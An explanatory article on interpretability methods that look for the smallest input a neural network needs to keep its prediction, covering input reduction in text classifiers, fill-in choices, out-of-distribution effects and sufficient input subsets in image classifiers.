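# How researchers identify the input information a neural network needs to keep its prediction

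## What it means for a network to need part of its input

To find out why a neural network made a particular prediction, researchers often remove information from the input and check whether the prediction changes. A network that labels a photograph "dog" may give the same label when everything except the dog's head, including the lawn and the owner's hand, is replaced with grey. In some sense, the network didn't need the lawn or the hand. Taken to its limit, this test becomes a search for the smallest or simplest input that still produces the same prediction.

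People outside research also depend on knowing which input information a network needs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions clinicians, who check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and American lenders, who must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, even when a machine-learning model produced it. Researchers have to turn "need" into a measurement, which is difficult because several reasonable measurements give different answers for the same network and input.

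### Classifiers, gradients, masks and fill-ins

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a probability for each class. For a photograph and the classes dog, wolf and fox, the output f(x) might be (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The label is the class with the highest probability, here dog, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.70. When researchers measure confidence on an altered version of the photograph, they still use the probability of "dog", even if "wolf" is now more probable.

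The gradient with respect to the input lists how fast an output changes as each input value changes. For example, if brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the dog probability by 0.002, the entry for that pixel is about 0.2. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used this gradient to score how much each word mattered to a text classifier, and it did much worse than the other methods they compared. One likely reason is that a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole word.

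A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss changes as each one increases. If raising one parameter by 0.01 would lower the training loss by 0.03, its entry in the gradient is about −3. Training uses these rates to adjust the network, and *When Less Is More* (Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues, 2022) uses them to compare an original image with a simplified one.

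A mask gives each element of the input a number from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). For the review "a dull film", the mask (0, 1, 0) keeps only "dull". Most networks cannot accept input with missing elements, so each removed element is replaced with a substitute called the fill-in. In this example, a neutral placeholder could replace "a" and "film". A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the original with the fill-in. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.8 with a mask value of 0.25 and a fill-in of 0.4 becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

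For images, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region as common fill-ins, and they see no clear justification for any of them. For text, Hase and colleagues compared five options:

- placing a special mask token where the word was;
- setting the word's internal numbers to zero;
- cutting the word out so that the text closes up;
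- blocking the network's attention to the word;
- averaging the prediction over plausible substitutes that a second model proposes.

### The common problem

Call the original input x and the reduced input x′. Let D be a prediction-difference loss, a quantity that grows as the two outputs move apart. The search for what the network needs is then an optimisation problem:

minimise size(x′) subject to D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε

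The tolerance ε says how much change in the output is acceptable. A second version drops the hard limit and adds the two quantities together:

minimise D(f(x), f(x′)) + λ · size(x′)

The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes keeping information. At λ = 0 the original input is already a perfect solution, and as λ rises the search discards more and accepts a larger change in the output. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) wrote down both versions in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, the first for sets of kept elements and the second for masks. They took the idea from the theory of lossy compression, where an engineer trades the length of a file against the error in the reconstruction. They fill the gaps randomly, so their D is an average over many fillings of the same gaps.

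The formula leaves a good deal open. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, went through 26 explanation methods and found that three decisions determine each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the influence of each feature. A method that looks for a minimal input has to settle four things: a size measure, a preservation criterion, a fill-in and a search procedure. (Where a method redraws the whole image, the program that does the drawing takes over the job of the fill-in.)

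Without a measure of size, the problem has no interesting answer. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks over the same image of a digit. The network predicts correctly from either one, although the second keeps far more of the picture, including parts with no bearing on the prediction. The masks scored 0.981 and 0.986 on a standard test that reinserts the marked pixels, and both scored 0.118 on the matching deletion test. Only a score with an explicit penalty for size separated them, at 0.617 and −0.019. When a method deletes parts of the input, the size measure can be a count of words or a fraction of pixels. A newly synthesised image has no kept pixels to count, so Schirrmeister and colleagues measure its encoding length in bits per dimension.

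Search is hard because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added word. A 20-word sentence has 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million, and each would need its own run of the network. A greedy search starts from the full sentence and tries deleting each word separately. It makes the least harmful deletion that still satisfies the criterion, then repeats until no deletion is allowed. For 20 words that takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 trials. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) applies this procedure to the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. It proves that no single step can be removed from the result without violating the criterion, but there may still be a smaller set that can be found only by changing several steps at once.

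Macdonald and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a set much closer in size to the smallest sufficient one than the full input is. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary searches often find small sets. But when a search leaves five words, we know only that those five are enough to keep the prediction, not whether four would have been.

### Sufficient and necessary information

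Suppose a classifier labels a review positive, always with the same confidence, whenever the review contains "superb" or "moving", and negative otherwise. The review reads "superb acting, moving story". Either word alone is enough to keep the label positive, so the label changes to negative only if both are removed.

Each of the two words is therefore a sufficient subset, meaning it preserves the prediction by itself. Each is also subset-minimal, since the only smaller set is the empty one, which gives the wrong label. But neither word is necessary, because the prediction stays the same when only one is removed. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) describes the same pattern abstractly and gives a condition that would rule it out. If the overlap of any two sufficient sets were always sufficient, intersecting all of them would leave a single smallest sufficient set. That condition fails here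 because {superb} and {moving} have no words in common, and the empty set is not sufficient.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call a feature necessary for a prediction if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. In one of their examples, a small decision tree recommends a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. Duration and rating together are enough to determine the recommendation, and so are duration and year. Duration is therefore necessary, while rating and year are relevant but not necessary.

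Redundant cues cause two practical problems. First, a search for a minimal input returns only one sufficient set, and which one may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the order of deletion. If the search removes "superb" first, "moving" becomes the explanation. Second, deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gives both words a score of zero, because either word is enough without the other. Chowdhury and Manocha warn of the same problem for reasoning steps that can substitute for each other.

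A whole set of features can also be necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity with a tolerance ε. A set is ε-sufficient if keeping it and averaging over fill-ins for the rest leaves the output within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of the baseline, the network's average output when every feature is filled in. {superb} is sufficient but not necessary, because "moving" remains when "superb" is removed, while the pair {superb, moving} is both. The paper proposes searching for small sets with a low weighted sum of the two errors.

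Researchers who grade explanations of text classifiers use a related pair of scores. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the chosen words are deleted, so higher is better. An explanation that names only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as naming "acting". Shanklin and colleagues show that the two scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that choosing between them is not a neutral decision about measurement. Researchers who use a method that minimises a sufficient input have chosen sufficiency, because the method finds one part of the input that is enough, and other parts may have been enough as well.

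### When a prediction counts as preserved

The simplest preservation criterion is that the label stays the same. It works even for a system that outputs only its answer. Chowdhury and Manocha call it coarse, since two inputs can share a top answer but differ widely in how the remaining probability is spread. A threshold criterion also requires confidence in the original label to stay above some value, such as 0.65.

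Other criteria measure a distance from the original output. Half the squared difference in the top class is ½(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of the original label before and after the reduction. Macdonald and colleagues use this quantity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes in every class:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i on the original input, and qᵢ is the probability it gives that class on the reduced input. The sum is zero only when the two outputs are equal, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

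Take the photograph with output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and two reduced versions of it, A and B.

| | Reduced input A | Reduced input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output (dog, wolf, fox) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) |
| Same label? | yes | yes |
| Confidence at least 0.65? | no | yes |
| Confidence lost | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Half squared difference, top class | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| KL(original ‖ reduced), in nats | 0.027 | 0.79 |

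The same-label test does not distinguish A from B. A threshold favours B, which passes at any level up to 0.99. The sufficiency score also favours B, because it counts B's extra confidence as a gain. However, B is about eight times as far from the original output as A when measured by half the squared difference, and about thirty times as far by KL divergence. Most of B's KL divergence comes from the wolf class, whose probability falls from 0.20 in the original output to 0.005 in B. This ratio of 40 contributes 0.20 × ln 40 ≈ 0.74 to the sum.

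The squared difference compares only the top class's probability, so a reduced input with output (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) has a distance of 0 even though fox has replaced wolf as the second most likely class. The KL divergence for the same change is 0.19. KL divergence, however, depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping the original and reduced outputs changes B's value from 0.79 to 0.31.

The right criterion depends on the question. B is a good answer to "what is enough for the label dog?" but a poor answer to "what produced this output?", because it leaves out whatever made wolf a serious candidate. Cases like B are common in practice. Hase and colleagues searched for the words that best kept a classifier's confidence on Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions paired with documents. Their best method reached an average sufficiency score of about −21 percentage points, which means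 the network was far more confident when given the selected words than when given the full document.

A criterion must also specify how many fill-ins the prediction has to hold for. It may test only one, such as a black rectangle, or average over random ones. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, requires the label to stay the same with at least a chosen probability τ. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires a formal guarantee that the label stays the same for every allowed value of the removed features. A subset can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "sufficient" means little unless the fill-in and the threshold are known.

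### Reduced inputs unlike the training data

Training fits a network to a certain kind of input, such as ordinary photographs or complete sentences. Researchers call inputs of other kinds, such as a photograph full of black squares, out-of-distribution. The network still returns probabilities for them, but training did nothing to make those probabilities sensible.

Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of an image of a flatworm and gave the result to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Depending on which patches they removed, the label became crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling. The grid of black squares resembles a crossword, and this pattern had become the strongest evidence in the picture. Across many images, the network's labels had little connection to the original content once a quarter of the image was black.

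The errors can also be biased toward one class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly outputs "tumor" on a clean scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumor is still visible. They measure this bias with KL divergence again, this time comparing how often each class is predicted on masked scans and on clean ones.

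In those cases the network lost its prediction for a bad reason. A search for minimal inputs runs the opposite risk, because the values used to hide the rest of the input may themselves preserve the prediction. If black patches push a classifier towards "healthy", a scan that it already labelled healthy may keep that label under almost any mask. The search would then report a nearly empty image as sufficient, although the result would mostly describe the effect of black patches.

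Researchers disagree about why it is a problem to test a network on inputs unlike its training data. An earlier argument, which Hase and colleagues trace to Hooker and co-authors, holds that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained network there is no such ambiguity, because the features were replaced and the output changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned, when it may partly reflect how the network was initialized. Suppose a network is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, then tested by replacing the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Its output for that token is unrelated to the training data and depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights.

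To test how much this unfamiliarity matters, they also trained a second set of networks on both ordinary and randomly reduced texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a simple random search had found fragments that preserved the standard networks' confidence almost perfectly, with a sufficiency score of −1.5 points. With the retrained networks, the same search's score worsened to 15.4. Its scores changed much less on the other datasets. The SNLI result suggests that some of the tiny fragments looked sufficient because they were unfamiliar to the standard networks, which makes it easier to find an input that sends confidence to an extreme. It does not show what the standard networks relied on, because the retrained networks are different networks.

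The choice of fill-in can determine whether a test distinguishes explanation methods from a random ordering. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order of importance given by several explanation methods and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. With a black fill-in, darker than anything in the scans, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the network's attention to the removed patches, the two best methods scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. The ranking of the top two methods also changed with the fill-in, but by less than the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that the black fill-in shrank the gap between the methods and random order, which the researchers think probably happened because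 the inputs were unfamiliar to the network. This evidence comes from a single classifier that was right 57% of the time.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may answer from knowledge stored in its parameters and make little use of the input text. If a model is asked which city is the capital of France and given a passage about Paris, it will give the same answer after the whole passage is deleted. This shows that the passage was unnecessary, but not that the few remaining words contained the answer.

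Several remedies exist, each with drawbacks. Researchers who can retrain the network can train it on reduced inputs, but this changes the network they are studying. Jain and colleagues found that leaving out patches avoids most of the problem in image networks that process a picture as separate patches, but older designs need a complete image. Sridhar and colleagues keep the network unchanged and learn a small correction to its outputs. Another option is to fill the gaps with realistic content, but in text experiments by Hase and colleagues, averaging over plausible substitute words often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best alternative, which was either the plain mask token or blocked attention.

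## Removing words until the answer would change

A common way to explain a text classifier's prediction is a heatmap that colours the words with the highest importance scores. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested these scores by repeatedly deleting the word with the lowest score for as long as the prediction stayed the same, a procedure they called input reduction. This often left one or two words that made no sense to a reader, whereas accurate scores should have left the important words.

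### Scoring and deleting words

The score behind the procedure is leave-one-out importance, the confidence with a word minus the confidence without it:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here y is the label the network gives the original input x, and x₋ᵢ is the same text without word i. If removing a word lowers the network's confidence in y from 0.90 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.30. A negative score means the network is more confident in y without the word.

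The exact score takes a separate run of the network for every word, so Feng and colleagues estimated it from the gradient. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, the word's embedding eᵢ. The estimate is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient of the confidence with respect to it:

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∇f(y | x)

The dot product of an embedding of (0.5, −0.2) and a gradient of (0.4, 0.1) is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. This is a straight-line estimate of the confidence lost if every number in the embedding were set to zero. Scoring all the words takes one forward and one backward pass, and Feng and colleagues report that the estimate picked the same words for deletion as the exact score. The gradient method that did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues added up the entries of the gradient without multiplying them by the embedding.

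The basic method is a greedy search. It recomputes these estimates after each deletion and stops when the next deletion would change the label. Because a single path can miss shorter results, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and tries deleting any of the k least important words from each. They set k to five and lowered it as the text got shorter, down to one when four words were left.

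Researchers tried removing words this way on three tasks. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the network answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image whole. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The network's confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to "did", and confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

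### The Broncos question

One complete sequence of removals shows where the remaining words stop making sense. The network reads a paragraph about two American football teams. The Panthers trained at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and each team had its own hotel. The network gives one probability for where the answer starts and another for where it ends. Its answer is "Stanford University" at every step.

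| Question | Start | End | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the (first) |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
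| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

After the first deletion, a human can no longer answer the question, because it could be about either team. The network's confidence hardly changes until "Where" is deleted, and even then its answer stays the same.

"Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the original question, so a heatmap would have left it uncoloured too. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the score, which correctly showed that the name made little difference. The path doesn't show what the network would have answered if the question had named the Panthers. That would test more directly whether the network used the team's name, since a network can use a name when it is present and still have a default answer that happens to be right when the name is missing.

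### Tests with people

To test whether people could still answer from the reduced inputs, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the network had got right. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. Workers also saw each original beside two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and one by deleting the same number of words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

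| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The networks give the same answers on both versions because the search rejects any deletion that changes them.

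The SNLI results are harder to interpret than the SQuAD and VQA results. Guessing evenly among the three labels would score 33%, and the workers scored below that on entailment examples but above 50% on the other two classes. They probably defaulted to "neutral" or "contradiction" when a fragment was uninformative, which would exaggerate the drop in accuracy on entailment and understate it on the other two classes. The unweighted average of the three classes falls from 69% to 47%.

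### Overconfidence and shifting importance

Feng and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. Standard training rewards a network for putting high probability on the correct label and includes no examples where the right response is to be unsure, so the network does not learn to lower its confidence on a meaningless fragment. Earlier research had found that some image classifiers also label pure noise confidently.

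The researchers tested one version of this idea, that the problem comes from overfitting late in training. Input reduction gave similar results on copies of the SQuAD network saved after every pass through the training data, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They also doubted that temperature scaling would help. This standard correction divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on average. It can't change which answer ranks first, and it treats meaningless inputs the same as any others.

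Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) later tested such corrections in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They used the same gradient estimate to drop the least important half of the words from texts in five datasets. RoBERTa, a larger and more recent language network, kept its label in 69% to 83% of cases, though crowd workers judged 86% of the shortened texts incomprehensible. Three methods of correcting confidence, including temperature scaling, worked on ordinary text. But on one dataset, the network had kept its label on 60.7% of texts corrupted using the gradient, and after correction it still did so on 59.2% to 60.3%. If overconfidence is the explanation, it must be specific to strange inputs, since a network can be overconfident on those even when its confidence on normal inputs is about right.

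The second explanation is that importance scores can change sharply after each deletion. One SQuAD question asked "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the search deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important remaining word. After it deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important, so the search deleted it next. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that a deletion barely changes the prediction but greatly changes the gradient. The search can therefore delete words that were important a step earlier, even though each deletion seems harmless.

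Importance scores can change as words are deleted even when the scoring method is working correctly. In the review with "superb" and "moving", either word was enough for a positive label, so deleting one should make the other decisive. A heatmap describes only the sentence it was computed for, so it can't reliably predict what would happen after six deletions.

### Training the network to be unsure

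Feng and colleagues' remedy follows from the first explanation. They ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the reduced inputs x̃, and trained the network further to maximise

Σ ln f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct labels on ordinary examples, and the second rewards uncertainty on the fragments. H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. For three classes, it is 1.10 at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and 0.11 at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums.

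| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score on full inputs | 77.41 → 78.03 | 85.71 → 85.72 | 61.61 → 61.54 |
| Words left after input reduction | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". Human scores on the reduced inputs rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60% to 51.85% on VQA. On SNLI, scores rose by three to five points for entailment and contradiction but fell by two points for neutral.

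Feng and colleagues trained the network on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths to check whether it had simply learned to be less confident on short texts. This did not make the reduced inputs any longer, so the network had learned something from the fragments found by the search that it did not learn from random ones. People still scored far lower on the reduced SQuAD questions than the 80.58 they scored on full ones.

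Later tests found that this kind of training can reduce performance. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, applied a similar penalty to BERT, a pretrained language network, on six question-answering datasets. Average F1 fell by 0.2 points on the dataset used for training and by 2.7 on other datasets. The effect varied a lot, and the network trained on SQuAD improved by 3.1 points on deliberately misleading questions. Gupta and colleagues found that entropy training reduced agreement with the original labels on corrupted text to about 35%, but sometimes lowered accuracy on normal text by more than a point. Adding an "invalid" label worked better, and networks trained with it gave that label to at least 95% of the corrupted texts on each dataset.

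### Did the network rely on the words that were left?

When the search leaves only a word like "did", the network may really rely on that word, however odd that seems to us. Alternatively, the search may have reached inputs for which the network's confidence is no longer meaningful, and found a fragment that happens to give the same answer.

Other networks also respond to the fragments, which suggests that the fragments are not accidents of one network. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different design, which produced the same label 81.3% of the time. Longpre and colleagues compared the fragments that different networks produce, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either fragment. Fragments from copies of BERT trained from different random starting points overlapped by 57.1% on average, against 13.8%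 for random fragments. Overlap between networks of different designs was lower, at 26% to 32%, but still about twice the random level. Fragments made by a network trained on one dataset also helped networks trained on others, closing on average 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments may carry useful signals that people don't recognise, and they reject overconfidence as the cause. They argue that pretrained networks generally have better calibrated confidence than older ones, yet their SQuAD fragments were just as short, at 2.32 words for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. This is weak evidence against overconfidence on fragments in particular, especially since BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of SQuAD cases. (Some rise is expected, because the search always makes the deletion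 that leaves confidence highest.) They also report that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. In those cases the network produced its answer from the paragraph alone, with no question words left to rely on.

The clearest evidence for the second reading comes from an artificial task where the correct probabilities are known. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues trained networks on strings of 17 random binary digits followed by the digit that occurred more often. A network that sees only a few of the digits should be unsure of the last one. The predictions of a network trained only on complete strings did not reflect this uncertainty, while those of a network trained with random deletions came close to the correct probabilities. Both did equally well on complete strings, so good performance on complete strings is little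 evidence of appropriate confidence on fragments. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a similar fault. When its only context was the word "the" at any position after the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

Both readings can be partly true, since networks trained on similar text may learn the same unjustified patterns. Input reduction gives good evidence that the network did not need "Broncos" to produce its answer. It gives much weaker evidence that "did" was the reason for the answer about Tesla, because the network never received a one-word question in ordinary use.

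Input reduction suits sentiment analysis better, because a single word often indicates the label. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used it to explain errors by BERT classifiers, without removing the words that named the thing under review. The standard classifier wrongly labeled "The staff should be a bit more friendly" as positive, and the reduced input still contained "friendly". A version trained further on restaurant reviews correctly labeled the sentence as negative, and its reduced input still contained "should". Rietzler and colleagues considered most of the fragments they discussed meaningful, but they discussed only about a dozen sentences and did not test the fragments with other readers.

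### From deletion to larger language models

Vafa and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with no words and repeatedly adding the one that most raised the probability of the original prediction, until that prediction ranked first. GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling. Before searching, they trained the model further on texts with words missing at random, so that it could predict sensibly from only a few words.

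Researchers still use leave-one-out importance on much larger models, usually removing whole sentences or paragraphs instead of words. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) measured how much the log-probability of a model's response falls when one passage is missing from its context. They made this up to 300 times faster for a 70-billion-parameter model, partly by scoring the passages with a smaller model from the same family. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the large one. Their shortcuts recovered the most important passages better than a score based on gradient size. Other researchers delete parts of the prompt itself. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed 65.3% of the characters on average without changing the content of the output.

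Unlike the classifiers of 2018, a language model can reply that it lacks the information to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether 20 models did so, partly by using maths and science problems with everything before the final question removed. The models often gave a definite answer anyway, and larger ones were hardly better. Further training for step-by-step reasoning made models abstain 24% less often on average, and some invented the missing facts. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models did worse than versions without reasoning training, and that they wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Like entropy training, its remedy changes what the network learns to do when information is missing, but it rewards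 the model for stopping early and declining to answer.

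## The few pixels that keep an image classifier confident

Input reduction preserves a text classifier's label but not its confidence. Carter, Mueller and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *What made you do this?* (2018). They looked for a "sufficient input subset", a small set of input elements that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold when average values replace everything else. The same four researchers applied the idea to standard image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The networks stayed confident on scattered pixels that people could not recognise, much as text classifiers had on nonsensical reduced text.

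### Backward selection

Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class and τ the threshold, for example 0.99. For a set of pixels S, let x_S be the image with the pixels in S unchanged and the fill-in everywhere else. The aim is to find a small S with

f(x_S) ≥ τ

The search first masks pixels greedily, at each step choosing the one whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least, until the whole image is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold τ.

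Unlike input reduction, the first stage continues until no pixels are left, because confidence can fall below the threshold τ and then recover. Suppose τ is 0.95 and the confidence is 0.98 with five pixels left, 0.97 with four, 0.91 with three, 0.96 with two and 0.60 with one. A search that stopped at the first failure would keep four pixels, but adding pixels back, starting with the last one removed, shows that two are enough.

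Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single pixel from the set their greedy search finds takes the confidence below the threshold τ. As with other greedy searches, the set may not be subset-minimal, since removing several pixels at once could leave the confidence at or above τ.

The method can also look for redundant cues. After finding one subset, it masks that subset and searches the remaining elements for another, stopping when the model's confidence on what remains falls below τ. For the review "superb acting, moving story", it would return both {superb} and {moving}. The subsets can't overlap, so in the film example, where duration is enough with either rating or year, it would return only one of the two pairs.

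The method replaces each hidden pixel with that pixel's average value across the data. Carter and colleagues reasoned that an average input should not lead to a noteworthy decision. Random values drawn from the data changed predictions by about the same amount, but using them would have slowed the search and made its results vary between runs. If the average input itself reaches the confidence threshold τ, the method returns nothing, because the network would give that answer by default.

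### Ranking pixels by gradient

Trying every remaining pixel at every step takes about p²/2 runs of the network for an image of p pixels. That is roughly 525,000 runs for a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The images in this experiment from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, had 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, so one search would have taken about four billion runs.

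Carter and colleagues therefore introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. Let m be the mask. After the usual normalisation the average pixel value is zero, so multiplying the image by the mask puts the average in every gap. The search ranks pixels by how fast the confidence changes with their mask values:

∂f/∂mᵢ = Σ xᵢ꜀ · ∂f/∂x′ᵢ꜀

Here x is the original image, x′ is the current masked image, and the sum runs over the three colour channels c of pixel i. The sum is the same kind of dot product that input reduction uses for words, with a pixel's colour values in place of an embedding. It estimates the confidence lost if the pixel fades to the average. If three pixels have entries of 0.04, 0.001 and −0.02, the search removes the pixel with −0.02 first.

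The search removes the k pixels with the lowest gradient entries, recomputes the gradient and repeats, which takes about p/k gradient evaluations for an image of p pixels. With k = 100, an ImageNet photograph needs about 900 evaluations, and the researchers could process 32 photographs in one or two minutes. The search runs the network on the final subset to confirm that it is sufficient. However, the subset may be larger than the one the original search would have found, and there is no longer a guarantee that every pixel in it is needed.

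The choice of search affects where the remaining pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version kept many pixels near the edges of the image, even when it removed only one pixel at a time, while the original search produced a different pattern. With one network, the original search left pixels gathered along the bottom border, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random instead of in a fixed order.

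### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters. ResNet20 is the smallest, with 0.27 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet18 and 14.7 million for VGG16. For each test image, the researchers kept the last 5% of pixels remaining in the backward search, about 51 pixels, and gave the resulting image to the same network.

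| | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Accuracy on the selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Accuracy on a random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Share of pixels needed for 99% confidence | 2.36% | 2.53% | 2.18% |

The first two rows match largely because the search chose pixels to preserve each network's own prediction, including its mistakes. The search did not guarantee that so few pixels would be enough. On average, the networks were between 0.012 and 0.035 more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images.

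Four people then tried to classify 100 of these images, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. Their accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains the small advantage over guessing with 5% of the pixels, since blue pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

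Researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. Averages for individual classes ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels it used traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

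Many of the pixels selected from ImageNet images lay along the borders, and Carter and colleagues concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But the gradient search had also favoured borders on CIFAR-10, where the original search mostly had not, so the search method may explain part of the pattern. The networks also differed in how much accuracy they kept with 10% of the pixels. Inception v3 fell from 77.2% on full images to 73.9%, while ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 45.1%.

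Overconfidence does not seem to fully explain why such small subsets are enough. After temperature scaling to correct for it, the average subset for ResNet18 grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, still far too little for a person to recognise. The average for VGG16 rose to 8.3%, but only 23 test images then reached the 99% confidence threshold, compared with 9,048 before.

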